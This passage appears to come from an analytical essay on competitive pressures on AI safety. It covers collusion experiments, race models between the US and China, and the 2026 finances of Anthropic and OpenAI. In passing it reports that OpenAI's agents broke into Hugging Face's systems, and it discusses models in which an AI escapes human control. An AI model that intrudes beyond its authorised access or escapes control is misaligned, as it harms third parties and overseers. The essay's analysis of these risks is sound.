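Both models let each company choose only once, and neither allows for an understanding between companies. Companies that compete repeatedly can hold back as long as the others do, and economists have a standard reason to expect the number of companies to matter in that case. For example, a company that breaks an understanding might take an entire market worth $12 billion a year, until the others retaliate a year later and nobody earns anything more. If two companies share the market equally, each earns $6 billion a year by keeping the understanding, so breaking it brings in as much as two years of restraint. If six companies share it, each earns $2 billion a year, so breaking it brings in as much as six years of restraint. A company that doubts the understanding will last that long has a good reason to break it first.

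Experiments on price-fixing show this effect with surprisingly few companies. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had participants act as companies that repeatedly chose how much to produce. The more they produced in total, the lower the price, so they could all earn more by producing less. Groups of two sometimes managed this without talking. Groups of three tended to produce about what theory predicts for companies that don't cooperate. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some came close to perfect competition.

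*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined the results of earlier experiments and reported two new ones. It found that collusion declined when the number of companies rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared groups of two, four, six and eight whose members could message each other with groups whose members couldn't. Messages raised profits at every size, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Two companies can often collude without talking, while in a large group even talking has a limited effect. Groups that had been able to talk also kept colluding after the experimenters cut off communication.

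Collusion hurts a seller's customers, but AI companies would need the same ability to hold back to keep up their safety tests. If the experiments carry over to AI, two or three leading developers have some chance of unspoken restraint, and ten have almost none unless they talk. But participants in these experiments could usually see the results of each other's choices after every round. An AI company can see when a rival releases a model, but not which tests the rival skipped, so restraint on safety is probably harder to maintain than a high price, however many companies there are.

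### Five parties at 90% each

People often make the problem of numbers look worse with a simple calculation. If five parties must all cooperate, and each does so with probability 0.9, the chance that all five do is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

With ten parties, it falls to 35%. This arithmetic holds only if the decisions are independent, meaning that knowing one party's choice doesn't help predict another's.

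AI companies' choices are almost certainly not independent, because the companies watch each other, answer to some of the same governments and react to the same accidents. Suppose all five companies obey a safety rule if a government enforces it and none do otherwise, and the chance of enforcement is 90%. Each company still has a 90% chance of cooperating, but the chance that all five cooperate is also 90%.

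A less extreme case gives a figure in between. Suppose there is an 80% chance that companies can verify each other's tests. If they can, each cooperates 99% of the time, and if they can't, each does so 54% of the time. Each company still cooperates 90% of the time on average, and the chance that all five cooperate is 77%.

If five companies each cooperate 90% of the time, the chance that all five cooperate at once is between 50% and 90%, depending on how their choices are related. It is 50% if no two companies ever defect at the same time, because their 10% chances of defecting then add up. That would be strange in a race, where one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow. The usual answer of 59%, which assumes the companies choose independently, is close to the bottom of the range, and the chance should be well above that for rivals who imitate each other.

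In Polborn's model, the companies' decisions are completely linked because every company matches the least strict one. The chance that all of them stay strict is therefore the chance that the most eager company is willing to stay strict, and multiplying five companies' probabilities would count that one decision five times.

Linked choices, though, make it far more likely that all five companies will defect together. They do so one time in ten in the example of the government rule, but would do so only once in 100,000 times if their decisions were independent. This is much worse if the danger comes from everyone dropping precautions at once. If a single defector is enough to cause a catastrophe, linked choices are still better, because there are more occasions when no company defects.

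The calculation also treats 0.9 as fixed. In the experiments, each participant became less willing to hold back as the group grew, so the chance for each company might be 0.9 in a group of two and 0.6 in a group of five. This drop in willingness is a better reason to worry about the number of companies than the multiplication is, and it can be changed. When six American companies signed the White House Accord in September, their decisions were linked, because the same government was asking all of them and each could expect the others to sign.

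### The cost of a smaller field

Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to influence their number. In Polborn's model, a merger that reduced three companies to two would leave the risk about the same, or raise it slightly if π were below 1. The merger might still help the remaining two reach an understanding, since pairs do much better than larger groups in the experiments. But a large improvement in either race model requires something close to a single developer.

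American companies can't eliminate competition by merging with each other, because the Chinese companies would remain. Judging by the past gaps Epoch has measured, a merged American project might lead them by four to seven months, and could use three of those months for testing without losing first place. That would be an improvement on the present, when a company can lose the lead by delaying a week. But the project would have to know its lead was that long and choose to use the time for safety. Even a company without rivals may skip a test if outsiders would bear most of the harm.

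A single developer would also have a great deal of power. Customers who objected to its conduct couldn't take their business elsewhere, and researchers who resigned in protest would have no other frontier company to join. A government that relied on the developer for defense would struggle to punish it. If the government controlled the developer, whoever led the government would have that power, and few people outside could check how they used it. If the developer's AI had a hidden flaw, everyone would depend on the flawed system, and there would be no comparable one to fall back on or to help find the problem.

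Matthew Petti argues in a September 2026 opinion piece for the libertarian magazine *Reason* that AI safety advocates are already pushing the technology toward "an unaccountable monopoly". He cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known people in AI safety. In the happier one, the US government forces the country's AI labs to merge under the president's control, and a world government run by a benevolent AI eventually takes over. Petti also argues that banning uncontrolled research would leave the public without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses of AI.

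The attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports his point about defense, because the company had to use another developer's open-weight model to investigate. If there were only one developer, a victim of its agents would have to ask that same developer for help.

Petti's charge of monopoly fits the proposals for a single national project much better than the laws states have passed so far. California, New York and Illinois don't limit how many companies may build frontier models. New York's law also exempts developers below its revenue threshold, so a new competitor can grow quite large before it has to comply.

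## Does hostility between the United States and China drive companies to cut safety?

In the race models, enmity measures how bad each rival thinks it would be for the other to win. The most obvious enmity in AI is between the United States and China, but their governments don't decide how long OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model. Hostility between the two countries can lower safety only by changing the rules companies face, the money they can earn or what their leaders believe they must do.

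### Talks and chip controls

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States in late September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists among the results an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

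The incident channel could help even governments that distrust each other. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into an American hospital by accident, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick call from Beijing might keep Washington from treating it as an attack. But neither government would learn from such a call how carefully the other's companies test their models.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump then told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's official account had one line on AI safety, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more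 specific, saying that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

That same week the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. Chinese companies could get around limits on buying them by renting computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this, which Bessent's own department helped write. The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers now need a license to use the chips if they provide significant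 computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The two governments are fighting over chips but are still willing to discuss accidents. In the models, that puts enmity well above 0 and probably below 1, though nobody has measured it more precisely.

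### How far behind are Chinese models?

A country that is far behind poses less of a threat, so the size of the gap affects how much pressure the rivalry can create. Epoch AI found that Chinese models take an average of seven months to reach a score that American models have already reached. Since 2023, every model that has led Epoch's index has come from the United States.

Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These figures don't necessarily conflict with a lag of several months. On Epoch's index, 3% of the leading score in September was about five points, or roughly four months of progress. Months are easier to interpret because the zero point of such an index is arbitrary.

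The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the skill being tested. Moonshot presents its Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But in a joint American and British test of cyberattack ability in July, K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Officials who worry about military uses would probably care more about that difference than about an overall index.

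### What Chinese developers do about safety

American opponents of a slowdown often argue that Chinese companies would carry on recklessly. Until recently, Chinese developers gave outsiders little evidence to the contrary. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only about 31 (3.6%) had a published safety report.

Several large companies have since done more. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, including independent tests for the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful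 version closed. Moonshot's and Alibaba's choices are the most telling, because they gave up something customers might have wanted.

Chinese regulators are moving in the same direction. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, and a government safety framework published in September now includes the risk of losing control of AI. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party has its own reason to care, since an AI that nobody controls could threaten its rule. That self-interest is a better reason to expect restraint than a friendly summit statement, but it applies more to some dangers than others. For example, the party might still want AI that can attack foreign networks, even if it fears losing control of AI at home.

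Thorbecke's account is an opinion column, and most of the steps it describes are only weeks or months old. A system card also doesn't prove that a model is safe. But the evidence weakens the claim that caution in America would simply give the lead to companies that take no precautions.

### How the rivalry reaches companies

Chip controls affect companies most directly, and they could either strengthen or weaken safety. If they widen the American lead, American companies can test for longer without a Chinese rival passing them. But Chinese companies have less computing power to divide between training and testing. Suppose a developer uses 10 of its 100 units of computing power for safety tests. If it loses 30 units and still wants to use 65 for training, it has at most 5 left for tests. The November rule shows that Washington is restricting chips because of the rivalry, but not that any Chinese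 developer has cut its tests in response.

Government contracts can also pressure a company to weaken its safeguards. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a military customer is expensive. But the dispute was about how the military could use a model, not how long the company tested it, and surveillance of Americans has little to do with China.

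The link to China is clearer in arguments for lighter regulation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 for its emphasis on national leadership. The plan also proposed repealing rules that hinder AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. When a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the institute replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, which had just announced a plan to develop superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

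Regulation helps stop other industries from racing to the bottom, so a US-China rivalry that blocks regulation could lead AI companies to cut safety even if their executives never think about China. But the rivalry hasn't blocked all regulation, as the state safety laws and the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 show.

Executives cite China too. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". China limits how much he is willing to slow down, but in the same essay he still argues for slowing down, coordinating with China on safety and keeping the chip controls.

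None of these cases shows a company dropping a safety test because of China. The strongest evidence concerns regulation, where officials and their allies openly cite the rivalry as a reason to require less of companies.

### Why a shared disaster might not deter either country

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that two hostile countries might not slow down even if a mistake could ruin them both, however large the disaster.

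In Tan's model, two countries are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability q the AI is safe and worth V, and the country that waited gets a share S of that value. With probability 1 − q there is a disaster, which costs each country D. The two payoffs are

deploy first: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

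let the rival deploy first: SqV − (1 − q)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines. Subtract the second from the first and it disappears, leaving

(1 − 2S)qV − I.

Suppose AGI is worth $10 trillion, has an 80% chance of being safe and costs $1 trillion to deploy, and the loser gets nothing. The table gives each country's expected payoff in trillions of dollars. The last column, which isn't part of Tan's comparison, gives the payoffs if nobody deploys.

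| Cost of a disaster to each country | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 0 |
| 200 | −33 | −40 | 0 |

Deploying first is $7 trillion better than coming second in both rows, so doubling the cost of the disaster doesn't change that choice. With the smaller disaster, a country prefers to go first whenever AGI is worth more than $1.25 trillion, but going first has a positive expected payoff only above $26.25 trillion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A larger disaster raises the region's upper limit but not its lower limit, so the region grows.

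The result depends on what each country thinks will happen if it waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would instead spend another year on safety and raise q from 80% to 90%, the expected loss from coming second would fall from $20 trillion to $10 trillion, which is less than the $13 trillion loss from deploying now. The size of the disaster would then matter again, because a larger one would make waiting more attractive.

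Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each country should assume that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. That assumption might hold in the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough, but it is a strong one for two governments that have just agreed to talk and still have years to make choices.

Distrust of a rival's safety work makes the result worse. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70% chance. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, letting the rival go first looks $10 trillion worse than it would if the country thought both AIs were equally safe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The more a country fears disaster, the more eager it is to build AI before a rival it considers careless. Amodei's remark about authoritarian states could reflect this fear, or a fear of what such states would do with a safe AI. Better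 evidence about Chinese safety work would reduce the premium but do little to ease the second fear.

Tan also shows that sharing the prize can remove the pressure. In the first row of the table, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize to eliminate both countries' incentive to deploy earlier than is best for the two together. It is hard to imagine these two governments agreeing to a nearly equal split.

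### When restraint can win

Abraham and colleagues at the research organization RAND model two countries that have not yet committed to racing. Each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

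Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4 and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning, the left side is 1.8. When c is below 1.8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, but when c is higher, they can also settle on a normal pace. At c = 3, for example, each gets 7 if both keep a normal pace, while a country that accelerates alone gets 5.8.

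Restraint is never guaranteed in this model. Once one country accelerates, both incur all of c whatever the other does, so c cancels out of the other's choice and it gains nothing by staying slow. At c = 3, it would get 2.2 by staying slow and 4 by accelerating too. Tan's result comes from the same cancellation, but here it occurs only after the rival has begun to race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any period and the countries earn ordinary profits until it does. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, those profits matter more than the final prize. With the numbers above and a 10% chance of AGI in each period, a normal pace remains stable as long as a country that accelerates alone earns no more than about 0.13 extra per period. So the more a country's companies can earn now by rushing, the harder it is to hold back, even if everyone fears how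 the race will end.

Roussel and colleagues make the most optimistic case. In their model, two countries can race or pause. Racing carries a 15% chance that the winner's AI escapes control, while pausing removes that danger but makes winning less likely. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control is worth −C to both countries. If W is 1, the winner takes everything, and C = 4 means that losing control is four times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. The variable σ measures how uncertain the outcome is for a given difference in capability. The table gives the ranges that follow from their formulas when the countries are level.

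| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, where C is 4, each country gets 0.5 if both pause. A country that races alone gets about 0.2, so neither wants to break a pause. But if its rival is racing, a country loses 0.18 on average by racing too and 0.31 by pausing alone. The outcome therefore depends on what each country expects the other to do.

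A lead changes this. If one country has an advantage of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 it sacrifices by pausing, and the other values are those in the first row, both countries race only when C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the follower races, and above 3.6 both pause. The United States leads this rivalry, so the model gives little support to the idea that China's presence makes American caution impossible. Whether a lead of several months is large enough depends on how long the pause lasts.

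The moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model is milder than the word suggests. A country that pauses takes full precautions but does not abandon the technology, so it can still win. The model therefore applies more to careful development than to a ban. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The evidence for their claim that governments increasingly fear losing control is also thin. They cite public statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. None of these measures C, and Trump's warning against regulation in Shenzhen suggests that the White House doesn't automatically share experts' concern.

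The RAND and moratorium models fit the present better than Tan's does, because no country is about to deploy an AI that would end the contest, and both governments can still respond to each other. Tan's model describes how they might behave if that changed. But all three models treat a country as a single player that chooses how careful its developers will be. The American government has no such control over Anthropic or OpenAI, and a company deciding whether to delay a release is also thinking about other companies.

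### A finish line or a market?

Much of the danger in these models comes from second place being worth so little. RAND acknowledges in its list of limitations that the rivalry may be different, with the United States concentrating on building the best AI systems and China on getting people to use good ones. China could use AI to improve its factories and hospitals without reaching AGI first.

Some market evidence supports this view. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, found that Chinese open-weight models are drastically cheaper to use than American frontier models. A model four months behind can still win many customers at that price. American policy is also partly about adoption. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its new chip rule alongside a commitment to spread American technology around the world.

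If the contest is mostly over customers, second place is worth a lot and the extreme results become less likely. In the table above, when the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a disaster needs to be only half as harmful for a pause to become stable. In RAND's model, raising the value of second place from 4 to 8 lowers the threshold for restraint from 1.8 to 0.6.

But competition for customers also leads companies to release models early to win contracts and to cut costs to match cheap competitors. In RAND's longer race, these ordinary profits are what can break restraint. This rivalry doesn't require hostility, since a Chinese company selling a cheaper model puts the same kind of pressure on OpenAI as an American one would.

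The view that the rivalry between the United States and China is about adoption seems to explain most of what companies do today, but it explains governments' fears less well. Officials restrict chips because they worry about military power as well as sales.

### Would American companies race without China?

Hostility between the United States and China almost certainly drives companies to cut safety. On Epoch's September scores, Anthropic was less than a month ahead of OpenAI and more than four months ahead of Moonshot, the closest Chinese company. If Anthropic alone had delayed its next model by three months, OpenAI would have passed it but Moonshot would not have. If every American company had delayed by three months, they would have stayed in the same order and kept a lead of more than a month over China, assuming Moonshot kept improving at the index's usual pace.

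The most immediate pressure on an American developer comes from other American developers. Amodei calls commercial competition that drives a race to the bottom "very real", and his company's closest competitor is in the same city. In the 2013 model, a large enough prize has the same effect as hostility, so the companies don't need to regard each other as enemies to cut safety.

China matters more when someone proposes a remedy. A law that made every American company run the same tests would remove much of the temptation to skip them, since no American rival could get ahead by skipping them. Chinese companies wouldn't have to obey it, so opponents can portray the law as helping China. That objection weakens as the American lead grows. A three-month delay would use up most of a four-month lead but less than half of an eight-month one, so disagreements over how far behind China is can affect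 how much safety testing American politicians are willing to require.

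## Do the companies have money to spare for safety?

A company that couldn't survive a three-month delay can't afford to take safety precautions that its competitors skip. Whether a developer could survive such a delay depends on which part of its accounts one looks at.

Suppose a developer sells $100 million of AI services in a quarter. Running its models for those customers costs $50 million, leaving a gross profit of $50 million, or a gross margin of 50%. It also spends $65 million on research, salaries and marketing, leaving an operating loss of $15 million. It pays $10 million of the salaries in shares, so it spends only $5 million more cash than it takes in each quarter, which is its cash burn. With $200 million in the bank, it could keep this up for ten years. But it has also signed contracts for $2 billion of extra computing power over the next five years, which will add $100 million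 a quarter to its spending, as much as its current revenue.

A company's gross margin shows how much it earns from one more customer, and so how much it loses when a delay drives one away. Its operating result shows whether sales cover all its costs, including research on future models. Its cash reserves and cash burn show how long it could last without new investors. Its commitments show what it will owe even if its customers leave.

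### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of its $17 billion revenue, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed short-term computing contracts, which cost it much more than long-term ones. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

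The company's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, the notes' recorded value rises and the company reports a loss, but it doesn't spend any cash.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from documents and people that reporters have had access to. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The adjusted loss leaves out pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Comparing the $10.9 billion with Anthropic's $567 million loss therefore understates how much more OpenAI lost. The table compares the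 two companies with and without pay in shares.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| As a share of revenue | +15% | −109% |
| Operating result including pay in shares | −$0.6 billion | about −$13.5 billion |
| As a share of revenue | −3% | about −135% |

Anthropic's adjusted figure also leaves out the donations, so this comparison isn't exact. The revenue figures aren't directly comparable either, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, counting the full sale records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while counting only the AI company's share records $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way,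 but counting the full sale makes the company look bigger.

Neither difference comes close to explaining the gap. OpenAI spends more than $2 for every $1 it takes in, even without counting pay in shares, though its adjusted loss was 150% of revenue a quarter earlier.

Gross margins are harder to find. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put Anthropic's at roughly 50%, with a projected rise toward 77% by 2028. The later accounts allow a rough check. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If that had been the whole cost of serving customers, the gross margin would have been 42%. Some of the computing power went to research, so 50% is plausible.

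Anthropic also had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and could borrow another $14.8 billion on an existing credit line. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised in total. In the first nine months of the year, its everyday business brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used.

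Anthropic's IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders could also sell shares in the offering, and the company receives nothing from those sales.

OpenAI doesn't have to publish its cash balance, but it raised $122 billion in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it recently completed the first $11 billion of another round, having put off its own share sale until 2027. If the adjusted loss were all cash, the money from March would last about 11 quarters at the third quarter's rate. But an operating loss can differ a lot from cash burn, because a company that buys a data center, for example, pays for it at once and spreads the cost over many years in its accounts. OpenAI isn't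 about to run out of money, but it depends on investors in a way that Anthropic currently doesn't.

### Thirteen years of revenue

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, but the total alone exaggerates the financial risk because the payments are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about half, $447.5 billion, is due through 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Contracts worth about $213.8 billion either allow Anthropic to exit or start only if certain conditions are met. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed price.

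The near-term payments are a better measure of whether the company can afford to wait. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Through 2030 the payments average about $105 billion a year. Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by more than half to cover them from sales alone, with nothing left for salaries.

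Anthropic's customers have promised much less. At the end of September, it had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue. Most customers pay for what they use and can stop whenever they like, but some of Anthropic's own contracts for computing power are "take-or-pay", which means it must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Its cash would cover a bad year or two, but not several years without sales growth, unless it could cancel or resell a lot of the capacity it had ordered.

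### Developers with a rich parent

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells satellite internet. SpaceX's share sale in June totaled $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). These parent companies can pay for AI research without persuading anyone that the AI business could survive by itself.

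Google caught up with OpenAI after going more than seven months without releasing a major new model. There is no sign that it waited for safety reasons, but a company that can go that long between major releases could also spend a few more weeks on testing.

Google also keeps some of the money when a customer leaves its Gemini for Anthropic's Claude, because it is an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing power. Sacra puts Anthropic's hosting commitment to Google at $121.3 billion or more. In terms of the 2013 race model, this lowers Google's enmity toward Anthropic, because Google benefits when Anthropic succeeds.

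An AI division with a rich parent company may still hurry. The parent's managers can move the money to another part of the business if the division falls behind, and a parent that sees AI as a threat to its main business may want to move faster than a startup does.

### What safety work costs

None of the leading developers seems to publish how much it spends on safety, either in money or as a share of its staff or computing power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is also hard to separate from spending on product quality. Training a model not to delete a customer's files, for example, serves both purposes. The same paper argues that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, which may pay off too late to help them in the race. A company could therefore truthfully report a large safety budget and still spend very little on the precautions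 that a race discourages.

Some individual safety costs are easier to estimate, and they are small compared with revenue. If each of the six METR evaluators at Anthropic cost $1 million a year, together they would cost less than 0.01% of the company's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computer time to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face, which equals between one and three and a half hours of its revenue. Adding 500 safety researchers at $1 million each, and $500 million of computing power for them, would cost Anthropic about 1.5% of its annual revenue.

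Computing power may be a tighter limit than money. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term capacity because it couldn't get enough any other way. In the third quarter it took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. If it moved $500 million worth of chips from customers to safety research and couldn't replace them, it might lose around $860 million in revenue. Anthropic could afford that loss, but it gives managers a reason to refuse the move even when the company has plenty of cash.

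Precautions that turn away business cost more. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out at $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these violations are purely commercial and not dangerous, but cutting off all these customers would cost far more than the 500 researchers.

### What waiting costs

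A company that delays a model loses the profit the model would have earned in the meantime, plus the later profit from customers who leave and don't come back.

Suppose Anthropic had held back its new models and features in the third quarter, and its revenue had stayed flat instead of growing by $5.4 billion. At a gross margin of 50%, it would have made $2.7 billion less profit. If it still had to pay for the idle chips, the loss would have been closer to $5.4 billion, though it could have used those chips for safety research. The delay would have cost between 2% and 4% of the company's cash and short-term investments.

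If a tenth of its customers also left for good, the company would lose $6.8 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, or $34 billion over five years, which is about a quarter of its cash and investments. This second cost is much less certain than the first because it depends on whether customers who leave during a delay return when the new model arrives. AI companies have overtaken one another so often that a short delay would not obviously be fatal. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work to whichever has the better model for the task. Such customers would leave quickly during a delay but would probably return.

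The same delay would have been harder on OpenAI. Its revenue grew by about $3.3 billion in the third quarter, and without that growth its adjusted loss could have been as high as $14.2 billion. New models and steep price cuts have also improved its position recently, and a pause would have interrupted that recovery.

The US government provided something close to a test of this on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The models were still unavailable when the essay appeared later that month. Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz gives other likely reasons, including unpopular Anthropic models and an impressive one from OpenAI, so the suspension may have had little to do with the slowdown. Even with slower growth, Anthropic took in more than OpenAI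 that quarter, and investors still bought its shares in November.

This is weak evidence about voluntary caution, because the government made Anthropic withdraw models it had already released. A company that pauses before release keeps its existing products on sale, which should make a pause cheaper than a withdrawal. But the company may fall behind in building the next model, which could cost much more than a few weeks of lost sales.

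### Can investors force a company to hurry?

Mills compares the rewards for speed with those for caution and argues that raising money can make a company less patient as well as more secure. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and the frontier developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn that money back. They also need to keep improving their models to justify their valuations.

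At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. If investors eventually want $1 of annual profit for every $25 of value, the company will need to earn $60 billion a year, about six times its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating income. A company that has sold shares on that expectation will find it harder to justify a decision to grow more slowly to its shareholders.

A company keeps the money investors paid for new shares even if its share price later falls. Shareholders can force it to hurry only if they can replace its managers or if it needs more money from them.

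Anthropic's shareholders can't easily replace its managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance profit against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders could therefore hardly claim to be surprised by a delay over safety.

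However, the company will need investors again if its revenue doesn't catch up with its commitments. Employees paid in shares also have a stake, because they lose money when a delay lowers the share price. OpenAI's staff received $2.6 billion in shares in a single quarter.

Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests that Anthropic's managers don't think they can wait long, whatever their shareholders want. In his view, they play down both the danger and their willingness to pay for safety. They also told investors that the company would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had a reason to sound ambitious in a document meant to sell shares, but securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. If Anthropic believes what it wrote, its $131 billion is mainly for competing with those rivals.

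The condition of thin margins therefore fits the industry poorly if it means that careful companies would go broke. Anthropic and the developers with rich parent companies could pay for almost any safety test and survive a delay of several months. OpenAI fits better, because it loses more than it earns and has to keep raising money. The companies can easily afford safety work, but financial slack also means being able to wait without falling behind rivals. It is much less clear that they can do this, because only Google has recently gone a long time between major models and then caught up.

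### When more money makes a race more dangerous

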